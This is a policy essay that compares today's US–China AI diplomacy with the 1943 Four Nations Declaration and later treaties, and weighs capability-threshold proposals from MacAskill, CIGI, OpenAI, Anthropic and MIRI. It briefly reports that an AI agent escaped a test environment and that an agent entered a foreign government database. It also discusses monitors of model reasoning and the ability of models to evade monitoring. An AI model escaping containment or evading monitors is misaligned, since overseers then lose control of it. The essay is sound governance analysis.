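| AI dialogue and incident channel, September | Announcement after the summit | The United States | What counts as an incident |
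| "Joint guardrails", November | Spoken remark | Trump | Which guardrails |
| AI "always under human control", November | China's account of the talks | China | What either side must do |
| Humans involved in military decisions, November | Spoken remark, absent from the written statements | Bessent | Whether China agrees with this description |

The firmest commitments in the table are those each government made alone. In 1943 the ministers had to settle the wording together because all four governments would sign the same text. Trump and Xi each described the Shenzhen talks in their own terms. That made agreement easier, but other countries cannot tell how much the two leaders actually agreed on.

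### A step towards an institution, or a substitute for one?

Both governments have said publicly that they should act together to keep AI within limits. Both also speak of human control, though Bessent applied it only to military decisions. Each promises other countries a share of AI's benefits and would like to supply them. Kratsios rejected a pause outright, and Fu put development alongside security. Neither government has publicly promised the other that it will stop or slow anything, accept inspections or support a new international body.

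It is reasonable to think the bilateral talks will lead further. To run an incident channel, American and Chinese officials need a common definition of an incident, which Bengio also asked the Council for. Once the two leading powers had a definition, other governments could adopt it, and an international body could collect reports in the same form. The great powers also did much of the early work on the United Nations among themselves. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the US–China deal, the coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own processes might eventually converge.

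The Cold War gives more support to the view that a bilateral agreement can make an international body seem less necessary. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits on missiles and checked each other's compliance by satellite rather than through an international inspectorate. If Washington and Beijing can warn each other about runaway agents, they will have addressed one of the dangers that most concern them both, and they may see less need for an organisation in which other states have votes. Australia, where an American agent entered a government database, would gain little from such an arrangement because neither country would be obliged to notify it.

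Each power also has another way to gain influence over the rest of the world, the United States through exports and China through WAICO. An institution that included both would have to offer more than these do, or prevent something that neither can prevent alone. Loss of control over AI is the most likely candidate, since the *Qiushi* essay and the American companies' warnings describe much the same danger. The Trump administration does not yet treat this danger as a reason for shared rules that would bind the United States.

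On present evidence, the talks are mainly a substitute for international governance. Kratsios wanted to keep dialogue from turning into governance, and the September arrangement fits that aim well. But Fearon's reason for doubting vague agreements suggests that joint work on verification would change this assessment. The two governments could begin with the incident channel by testing whether each can confirm the other's explanation of an incident. They could also publish their definition of an incident, so that Australia and everyone else could report in the same terms.

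## Proposals for agreements that take effect at a capability threshold

The United States refuses global limits on AI now, and China has not had to say which limits it would accept. Either government might still promise to act once AI systems reach a defined level of ability. Such a promise is easy to sign, especially for a government that doubts AI will ever reach that level. The leaders who signed the Call for Control mentioned such thresholds but did not define them.

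### MacAskill's convention

The philosopher MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, built a plan around the "intelligence explosion", a speed-up in technology as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, which AI might compress into a few months or years. The plan has five steps:

1. Its designers define in advance the point at which the explosion begins, using technical benchmarks, AI investment and economic indicators as guidelines.
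2. A panel of leading experts decides whether AI has reached that point.
3. The United States, which has promised this beforehand, pauses frontier development for one month and convenes an international convention.
4. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and do not try to steal model weights, the files that make up a trained model.
5. The delegates draft treaties on AI development, new weapons, the resources of space, the rights of digital beings, and the protection of democracy once armies and police forces no longer need people.

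Under the plan, countries agree in advance that the leading country stops first, but only for a month. In 1946, the Americans and Soviets could not agree on who would go first.

MacAskill compares the convention with the founding of the United Nations, when countries could become members partly as a reward for joining the war against the Axis. He calls the UN a "near miss" for meaningful global governance, and he overstates the American role when he says the United States wrote almost all of the Charter. The comparison works best for the admission rule. In 1945 some countries earned their invitations to San Francisco by declaring war before a deadline, and under this proposal countries would earn theirs by pausing. But pausing is a sacrifice only for a country that has frontier developers. Kenya could qualify without changing anything, while China would have to stop its leading companies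 and allow verification. In return, China could give "input" to a convention at which MacAskill expects the United States would probably still be "calling the shots".

### Would the United States keep the promise?

A country about to gain a decisive advantage has an obvious reason not to pause. MacAskill replies that pausing would make other countries less likely to steal American models, interrupt the supply of chips or take military action. He also expects political leaders to feel uneasy about a change that might make them lose their positions. Foreign threats matter only while other countries can still carry them out, so he wants the threshold to come before one country is far stronger than the rest.

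Short pauses are at least possible. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. A national pause would disadvantage each American company less than pausing alone, because its American rivals would have to stop too.

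A month could still be too long if the American lead were very short. MacAskill thinks the lead will probably be longer, but accepts that the plan might fail if it is not. Current estimates of about six months to a year leave some room, but they reflect the present pace of research. If AI had begun to speed up AI research, a month might bring far more progress than it does now, and officials in Washington would know this when the time came to pause.

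Another objection is that the treaties would have no force if the United States gained all the power soon afterwards. MacAskill answers that it might comply anyway, and that the delegates could build enforcement into the treaties, for example by requiring all further development to go through an international collaboration. Other countries could not rely on voluntary compliance. An international collaboration would give them real control, but their delegates would have one month to persuade the United States to share its lead.

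Governments could instead write substantive rules now, which MacAskill considers the most compelling alternative. Even fairly minimal rules might discourage racing and theft. He prefers a later convention because negotiators would know more by then, more people would take the danger seriously, and better AI systems could help them deliberate. He also expects a planned convention to encourage preparatory work, much as people draft most of a new constitution before the delegates meet.

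The history of the UN supports his case for early drafting. The San Francisco conference lasted two months, although its sponsors arrived with a nearly complete text and an agreed voting formula. Delegates meeting for only one month could do little more than adopt treaties that others had already drafted and argued over. A promise to meet is therefore much more useful if governments start drafting as soon as they make it.

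### A short treaty now, with protocols to follow

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) describes how governments could divide up that drafting. The discussion paper, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, proposes that governments quickly sign a framework convention whose main parts are an objective ("beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity), a set of principles, a regular conference of the member states, and procedures for reviewing progress and settling disputes. One suggested principle recognises "the necessity of international coordination and cooperation". This is close to the wording of clause 4, but the governments in 1943 recognised the necessity of an organisation.

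Governments could negotiate and sign each protocol separately, and the paper suggests nine possible subjects, including access to AI, the sharing of its profits, concentrations of power and military use. A dispute over profits would then not hold up an agreement on safety, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues want first because the harm could be catastrophic and might be only a few years away. Their safety protocol sorts AI systems into four levels of risk:

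- Negligible: countries need no common rules.
- Manageable: everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence that meets common standards.
- Tolerable: only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system.
- Unacceptable: nobody may develop the system until safety methods improve.

Most of these duties would apply only once a system reached the relevant level. If AI advanced slowly and researchers learned to control it, few systems would be subject to more than licensing. If it advanced quickly without reliable control, the joint laboratory itself would refrain from training the most powerful models.

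To save time, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would leave most new institutions out of the convention, negotiate the urgent protocols first and let a core group of countries begin. Where scientists disagreed about a risk, governments would act on the more cautious estimates. These measures would probably speed up the convention, but the safety protocol would still be very hard to agree on. The protocol's joint laboratory resembles the atomic authority that Lilienthal's consultants proposed in 1946. The United States and China would have to move their companies' most advanced work into the laboratory.

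### What worked for the ozone layer

The ozone treaties are the most encouraging precedent for this design, and MacAskill lists the Montreal Protocol among the specific treaties that have worked better than the League or the UN. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, promising to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer. They set no limit on any chemical because they could not agree on how to restrict chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They agreed to continue talks on a protocol, which they aimed to adopt in 1987. Two months later, British scientists published evidence of severe seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica.

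Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirty months after the Vienna Convention. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996.

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol made several choices that an AI protocol could copy. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals, had ratified it. An equivalent rule based on computing power would almost certainly require the United States to join. This would prevent an agreement among only countries with little computing power to control, but it would also let the United States block the agreement by staying out. The parties to the Montreal Protocol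 restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, which gave those countries a reason to do so. The parties could also tighten limits by a two-thirds vote, without a new round of ratification, as long as the majority represented at least half of the members' consumption.

The comparison with the Montreal Protocol is weaker on thresholds, because the Montreal cuts took effect on fixed dates and nobody had to declare that the danger had arrived. Governments could measure CFCs in tonnes and weight each chemical by the damage it did, whereas AI has no agreed unit of danger. No country could hope to dominate the others by making more CFCs. Manufacturers also expected to sell substitutes, but an AI developer that stops at a limit has none to sell.

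### Who decides that AI has crossed a threshold?

MacAskill gives the final decision to his panel of experts and treats benchmarks only as guidelines. The experts could therefore respond to a danger that no test covered. But governments would argue about who appointed them, and the panel members could disagree with each other.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that a scientific commission estimate how risky an AI system is and a council of governments decide how much risk to accept. Nuclear safety already works in a similar way. Regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year, and engineers estimate whether a design meets that limit. Governments could set a limit for AI now, but nobody can yet calculate whether a model meets it, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that the methods are at an early stage.

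Either body would depend on information that companies hold. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's latest charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best released model. Experts who could test only public models would have learned about it late, if at all.

### What should they measure?

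The number of calculations in a training run is the easiest quantity for outsiders to estimate, because it depends on chips and time, but it is becoming a poor guide to ability. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed these models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining might fail as companies turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

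Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but models soon get nearly everything on a given test right, and it stops distinguishing between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single scale and finds that it can detect rapid accelerations in progress, though someone would still have to keep adding harder tests.

AI's share of AI research is probably closest to what MacAskill worries about. OpenAI already tracks this. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record high in mid-August, but people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Only the company can see these figures, and a manager could keep them below a threshold by having someone approve work an AI system had done.

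### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested another measure on 22 November. Perplexity describes how surprised a model is by text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities q₁ to q_N, then

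perplexity = exp[−(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_N) / N]

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The model's perplexity is 4, so on average it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the better one.

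OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of roughly 2.7) for GPT-3.5, and about 0.76 (roughly 2.1) for the point at which models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

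*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal for developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. This pause would last until researchers reached the milestone, whereas MacAskill's threshold would start a meeting and a pause of fixed length.

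Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Governments could supply these details. In September, Lehane (2026) had asked them on OpenAI's behalf to develop common measures and decide when development should slow or stop, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. According to The Decoder, Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

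### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One drawback is that loss does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the results:

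| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. These two models are not exceptions. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from something other than pretraining.

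Kaplan also objected that companies could change the score by altering the training data or the format of the test. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity while hardly reducing the abilities that matter. Even without manipulation, a more accurate model can have worse perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that this can happen if the model's confidence has grown faster than its accuracy.

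If developers could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A pause might then end with a sudden jump in capability.

Companies' loss figures are not comparable, because each company tests on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their average losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the first models to solve open mathematical problems, even though it reflects no difference in ability. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many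 more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on average loss per token would stop Anthropic sooner. As OpenAI staff replied, this is fairly easy to correct by testing all models on the same text and dividing the total loss by the text's length in characters.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in rejecting a measure that would penalise it, but Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's models and does not depend on how Anthropic divides text. Pachocki had allowed for "other measurements" from the start, so the companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called perplexity a natural measure for many possible limits, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Perplexity seems useful alongside other warning measures, but unsafe to rely on alone. oaoage reports that Anthropic now wants to combine measures of general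 ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief adds that Kaplan mentioned placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which the OpenAI essays did not mention.

### Too early, too late or never

Choosing a fixed threshold involves predicting when models will reach it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the new one. If officials had chosen 0.70 as the threshold in 2025, expecting years to prepare, models would have reached it before most legislatures could pass a law.

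A threshold that comes too early causes different problems. If the panel declared an intelligence explosion and nothing unusual followed, companies would have lost a month's work and governments would take the next declaration less seriously. A meeting disrupts much less than a pause, so it can be called on weaker evidence. Governments could set a low threshold for an emergency meeting and a higher one for stopping work, and use the time between them to prepare inspections.

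The threshold may also never trigger a meeting, because developers reach dangerous capabilities in a way the chosen test does not cover, or keep a model just below the limit. This would be harder if any of several measures could trigger a meeting. It would also help to require governments to meet every six months whatever the tests showed, much as the parties to the ozone agreement had to review their limits at regular intervals. Nobody could then avoid the discussion by disputing a score. Governments could still attend and decide nothing, as members of the seabed authority did when their two-year deadline passed.

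### From a test result to a meeting

Suppose the United States and China have joined a framework convention. Its members have agreed to meet if any model can complete 80% of a set of long AI research projects without human help. An American company then tests an unreleased model, which completes 84% of them. The dates below are invented and fairly optimistic.

| Day | What should happen | How a company or state could stall |
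|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company records the result | It tests the model without its best tools, or calls it unfinished and postpones the test |
| 3 | The company reports to the US government | It claims that the result is preliminary or a trade secret |
| 10 | The government notifies the convention's secretariat | It classifies the report, or waits for its own experts |
| 31 | Outside evaluators repeat the test | The company offers an older version or limits access, and the government refuses visas or clearances |
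| 38 | The expert panel declares that the model has crossed the threshold | Members chosen by a reluctant state dispute the method, and a consensus rule lets them block the decision |
| 52 | Delegates meet | A state demands a vote on whether to meet, sends a junior official or stays away |

Delays in the first ten days are the most dangerous, because nobody outside the company and its government knows there is anything to complain about. Giving staff a safe way to contact the secretariat would reduce this risk, and the governments that signed the Paris Declaration have promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. After day 10, other governments can at least see who is causing a delay. The treaty could prevent a dispute about whether to meet by requiring delegates to assemble fourteen days after a declaration unless a majority votes to cancel. A single reluctant state could then stay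 away but could not stop the meeting.

Even if nobody stalls, OpenAI's loss would fall by about 0.022 in 52 days at the current pace, as much as it fell in a whole year between 2022 and 2025. If the United States began MacAskill's one-month pause on day 38, when the panel made its declaration, only sixteen days of the pause would be left when the delegates arrived on day 52.

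## How the cases differ from 1943, above all in lacking a shared enemy

A capability threshold could signal when to act, much as the approach of victory did in 1943, but governments would still lack a shared enemy. The four governments that signed the Four Nations Declaration were all at war with Germany. The IAEA, the seabed authority and the ozone treaties did not grow out of a wartime alliance, and an AI body would not either.

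| Case | Shared enemy | Expected end date | States with the capability | Who controlled it | Could others check? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General security, 1943 | Germany for all four, Japan for three | Victory, on an unknown date | Four great powers, counting China | Governments | The clauses set few duties that needed checking | A Charter in force within two years |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | None | None | One, with a second expected | Governments | Only with inspectors inside mines and plants | Failed talks |
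| IAEA, 1953–57 | None | None | Three with weapons | Mostly governments | Yes, at declared sites | An agency with narrow powers that later grew |
| Seabed, 1970 | None | None, though many expected mining soon | A few with the technology, none with a commercial mine | Mostly companies | Fairly easily, since mining needs large ships | An authority 24 years later, without the United States |
| Ozone, 1985–87 | None | Fixed dates for cuts | Mainly industrial countries | Companies | Yes, by counting tonnes produced | Steep cuts in CFCs |
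| Frontier AI, 2026 | None that governments agree on | None | Two leaders, the United States and China | Companies | Inspectors could count chips but hardly see new methods | Declarations so far, and WAICO without the United States |

Six cases cannot prove much, but they show that governments can found institutions without a common enemy. Governments have rarely given up military power without such an enemy, however. The atomic talks of 1946 failed over this issue, and the IAEA succeeded partly because no nuclear power had to disarm. Frontier AI is more like atomic energy than ozone protection in this respect, since the leading states expect it to affect which of them is stronger.

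### The argument from a common enemy

A sceptic could set out the case against copying 1943 in three steps:

1. A common enemy gave the four powers a motive to cooperate, a habit of acting together, a deadline and a test of who could join.
2. AI supplies none of these.
3. A similar declaration on AI is therefore unlikely, and would be empty if governments signed it.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that only an enemy can supply these four things.

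A shared enemy helps to explain why the four governments signed the declaration, but it did not make the United Nations work afterwards. Germany gave them a motive to stay together until it surrendered, though it is less clear that it gave them a motive to found an organisation. The Soviet Union was not at war with Japan, China's main enemy, and each signatory joined partly because it feared that its partners would withdraw after the war. The alliance did not last long without its enemy. By the end of 1946, little more than a year after Japan surrendered, the United States and the Soviet Union had reached deadlock over atomic weapons. The United Nations survived, but the veto kept the Security Council from acting against either of them.

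The Allies in 1943 had a habit of joint action. The United States and China have nothing comparable on AI, though they have some practice. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, as *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) notes. In November 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites that agreement and also describes how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The Americans presumably shared them because a Soviet accident could have killed Americans.

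Governments can also set a deadline without a war. The ozone negotiators met theirs, though the seabed authority's members did not. The 1943 declaration excluded Germany and Japan by limiting membership to "peace-loving" states, but a treaty can also distinguish members from outsiders through trade rules, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs and Belfield proposes for advanced chips.

Governments can write a deadline and a membership rule into a treaty, and they can build a habit of cooperation by working together, but they cannot create a motive by treaty. This is the sceptic's strongest point, and people have proposed more substitutes for the missing motive than for any of the other conditions.

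### Why wars make room for new institutions

The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations the Second, and the IAEA Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The political scientist Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, attributes this effect of major wars much more to what war does to the winners than to the enemy.

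A major war destroys the old rules and suddenly leaves one state much stronger than the others, with what Ikenberry calls a "windfall" of power. The winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they accept. Weaker states fear domination and abandonment, so the leading state has to reassure them. It does this by joining institutions that limit how it can use its power, which Ikenberry calls "strategic restraint". In return, the others commit to rules that suit the leader.

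Ikenberry argues that this bargain is easier when the gap in power is large, because the leader has more to offer and the others have more need of protection from it. It is also easier among democracies, which can make more believable promises than other states, partly because outsiders can see how they reach decisions and have some chance of influencing them. In 1815 Britain, the leading power, tried to bind the others through institutions, but a proposed security guarantee failed mainly because the undemocratic governments involved could not make binding commitments. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach in 1919 and blames its failure largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and on missed opportunities. The settlement of 1945 went furthest because the United States was so dominant and its main partners were democracies.

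The United Nations is not the best example of this theory. Roland's (2003) review of the book points out that Ikenberry describes two orders after 1945. The United States contained the communist countries with traditional military and economic power, and it bound itself to western Europe and Japan through shared institutions. The order that succeeded in Ikenberry's account was the one among the democracies, but the Four Nations Declaration led to an organisation that included the Soviet Union. An AI body that included China would face the same difficulty in making promises believable.

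The case for acting before anyone knows who will lead still holds, even though Ikenberry's theory implies that a large gap in power makes the bargain easier. A winner will offer terms that favour itself, and it gains most from fixing the rules quickly if it expects its advantage to shrink. A state that had superintelligence might expect its advantage to grow, and would then have much less reason to restrain itself.

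Other scholars doubt that institutions restrain powerful states at all. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account of how victors have used restraint but was sceptical of his idea of "binding institutions". Ikenberry's best reply is NATO, which continued after the Soviet threat disappeared. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998), he attributes the survival of such alliances to institutional ties and American restraint. He revisited the question in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), considering the Iraq War, the rise of China and the first Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. NATO shows that an institution can survive the loss of a shared enemy, although its members had spent forty years building it by then.

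### Could a technology have the same effect?

Ikenberry writes of "war or political upheaval", so his theory does not strictly require a war. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) uses the end of the Cold War as evidence that large shifts in power between great powers can happen peacefully. Governments responded to that shift by enlarging NATO and founding the World Trade Organization, among other things. But they added to the existing order rather than replacing it, and the same five states kept their vetoes in the Security Council.

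AI might shift power as much as a war does, but no government would have surrendered, and existing institutions would remain, with members who wanted to keep their seats. Governments might not even agree that power had shifted. He and colleagues consider it unlikely that one great power will soon monopolise a decisive breakthrough, because advanced technologies spread quickly. They expect AI to strengthen companies and wealthy individuals as well as states. If they are right, no single winner will be able to build a new order. Even if one power did monopolise such a breakthrough, its main rival would still have nuclear weapons.

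A rising technology can still lead to new institutions on a smaller scale. Chesterman treats the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes its success to clear scientific agreement on the danger, alternatives to the harmful chemicals, and financial help that made joining attractive to developing countries. Scientific agreement alone is not enough, since governments have it on climate change and still struggle to act. AI moves faster than either problem, and Chesterman sees "no consensus" about it. On this evidence, a rising technology is more likely to produce a specialised agreement than a general reordering like the one after 1945.

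### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has the most developed proposal for a substitute enemy, which is superintelligence itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement, which would stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers could make it safe. That could take decades. People could keep using existing models.

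The agreement would limit the number of calculations in a training run:

- Above 10²⁴ calculations, nobody could train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and would be under observation.
- Below 10²², they could train freely.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, four times the upper limit. To enforce the limits, governments would first find the world's existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility open to inspectors.

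Better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computation, so limiting chips would not be enough. The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers, which Scher and colleagues consider practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. If that failed, members could disrupt those countries' AI projects by other means.

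The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that could later admit others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but no one else did, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to sign, and suggested starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

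An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It proposes an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15, on which the Security Council's five permanent members would each have a seat but no veto. A simple majority could order an inspection, and the country concerned would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a forbidden project, even in a country that had never signed. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but that promise would not bind countries outside the treaty. Baruch also tried to end the veto over punishments in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused.

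### The argument for a defensive coalition

MIRI compares its agreement to a military coalition to explain why rivals might accept such burdens. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) defines a defensive coalition as one formed to defeat an urgent external threat, and gives seven examples of rivals or enemies who joined one. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia. Britain and France were allies in the Crimean War 39 years after the Napoleonic Wars ended. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran both fought the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, announced that "the Russian danger is therefore our danger".

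The argument from these examples is that rivals cooperate when they face something worse than each other, and that superintelligence is at least as serious a threat as Nazi Germany because it could destroy both the United States and China. On this view, deterrence cannot work, because some governments or companies will believe they can win the race and will not be put off by the danger. The states that want to survive must therefore make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence unsafely. That would be expensive, but the United States spent more than 40% of its annual output on the war effort at the peak of the Second World War, and stopping superintelligence should cost far less.

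The two governments do not need to be equally convinced of the danger. MIRI imagines that one is fairly confident superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Scher and colleagues add that governments could support a halt for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment, terrorism or a destabilised military balance. The 1943 alliance worked similarly, as its members faced different enemies and had different aims.

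MIRI also admits that "coalitions only last so long as their threat does". It answers that members can plan for what comes next while the threat still holds them together, as the Allies did at Bretton Woods in 1944. This supports agreeing on an institution early, because the coalition's members will have less reason to compromise later.

### An enemy built at home

The main objection is that the threat would come from the members' own laboratories. In all seven of MIRI's examples, the enemy was outside the coalition, and fighting it generally made each member stronger, or at least did not require members to disarm. Every tank American factories built strengthened the United States as well as the alliance. Under MIRI's agreement, the United States would contribute by cancelling its own training runs, and each cancellation would leave it weaker if China was cheating.

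Superintelligence could also bring enormous gains to whoever controls it. Nazi Germany had little to offer the Allies by 1943, but in 1939 it had offered Stalin an attractive deal. He signed a pact with Hitler, took eastern Poland and the Baltic states, and fought Germany only after it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. A government can therefore know that a neighbour is dangerous and still deal with it for the gains. The Soviet Union survived its mistake, though with terrible losses. If the warnings about superintelligence are right, a government that changed its mind only after losing control of it would probably be too late.

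Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a parallel from the Cold War, when some people said "better dead than Red", meaning that defeat was worse than nuclear war. Officials who think the same way about AI might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

MIRI anticipates much of this. It accepts that critics could say the threat "isn't clear, external, or actually defeatable", but expects the danger to become clearer with time. It also suggests imagining an advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center", which is a hostile foreign power in all but location. That image helps to explain the danger, but the conflict of interest remains because the data centre still belongs to a company that expects to profit from it. Experts also disagree about how large the threat is. In a 2023 survey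 that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most gave a lower figure.

A disease may be a better comparison than an army. Yang (2026) compares AI risk to a pathogen in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory endangers the country that was studying it along with everyone else, and that country gains nothing from the escape. The comparison fits the recent incidents with AI agents well. It fits models that have not escaped less well, because countries may expect owning them to help them lead the world, which no country expects from owning a virus.

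The United States and China thus share an interest in preventing loss of control, but it unites them less than a common enemy would. It could persuade them to share incident reports and safety methods, since they would give up little by doing so. Persuading them to stop developing superintelligence would probably require much stronger evidence that the first to build it would lose control of it.

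### Misuse by terrorists and criminals

Governments can more easily share a fear of non-state groups. More than 80 partners joined the coalition against ISIS, while Iran and Russia fought the group separately. No government would gain if terrorists used AI to design a biological weapon, which is why Amodei proposed starting with a ban on that use. An agreement could cover the security of model files, the sale of genetic material and warnings about new threats.

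However, a government that fears terrorists will want to deny them powerful AI while keeping it for itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly divides states allowed to have nuclear weapons from all others. Agreement on misuse could therefore produce a useful institution that did not affect the race between the United States and China. Such an agreement might also conflict with China's support for open-source AI through WAICO.

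### A serious accident

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a limited disaster might not bring governments together, as many people expect it to. The paper models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster harms both sides equally. An accident may convince both states that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. But a disaster would harm a state equally whether it won or lost the race, so the accident does not change the advantage of being first.

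As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and whichever state finishes first has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that harms each state by D. A state can expect 90 − 0.1D if it finishes first and −0.1D if its rival does. The difference is 90, however large D is. If a state believes that its own project has a 10% risk and its rival's has 20%, the difference becomes 90 + 0.1D. A worse disaster then gives the state more reason to finish first, because it thinks its rival is more likely to cause one.

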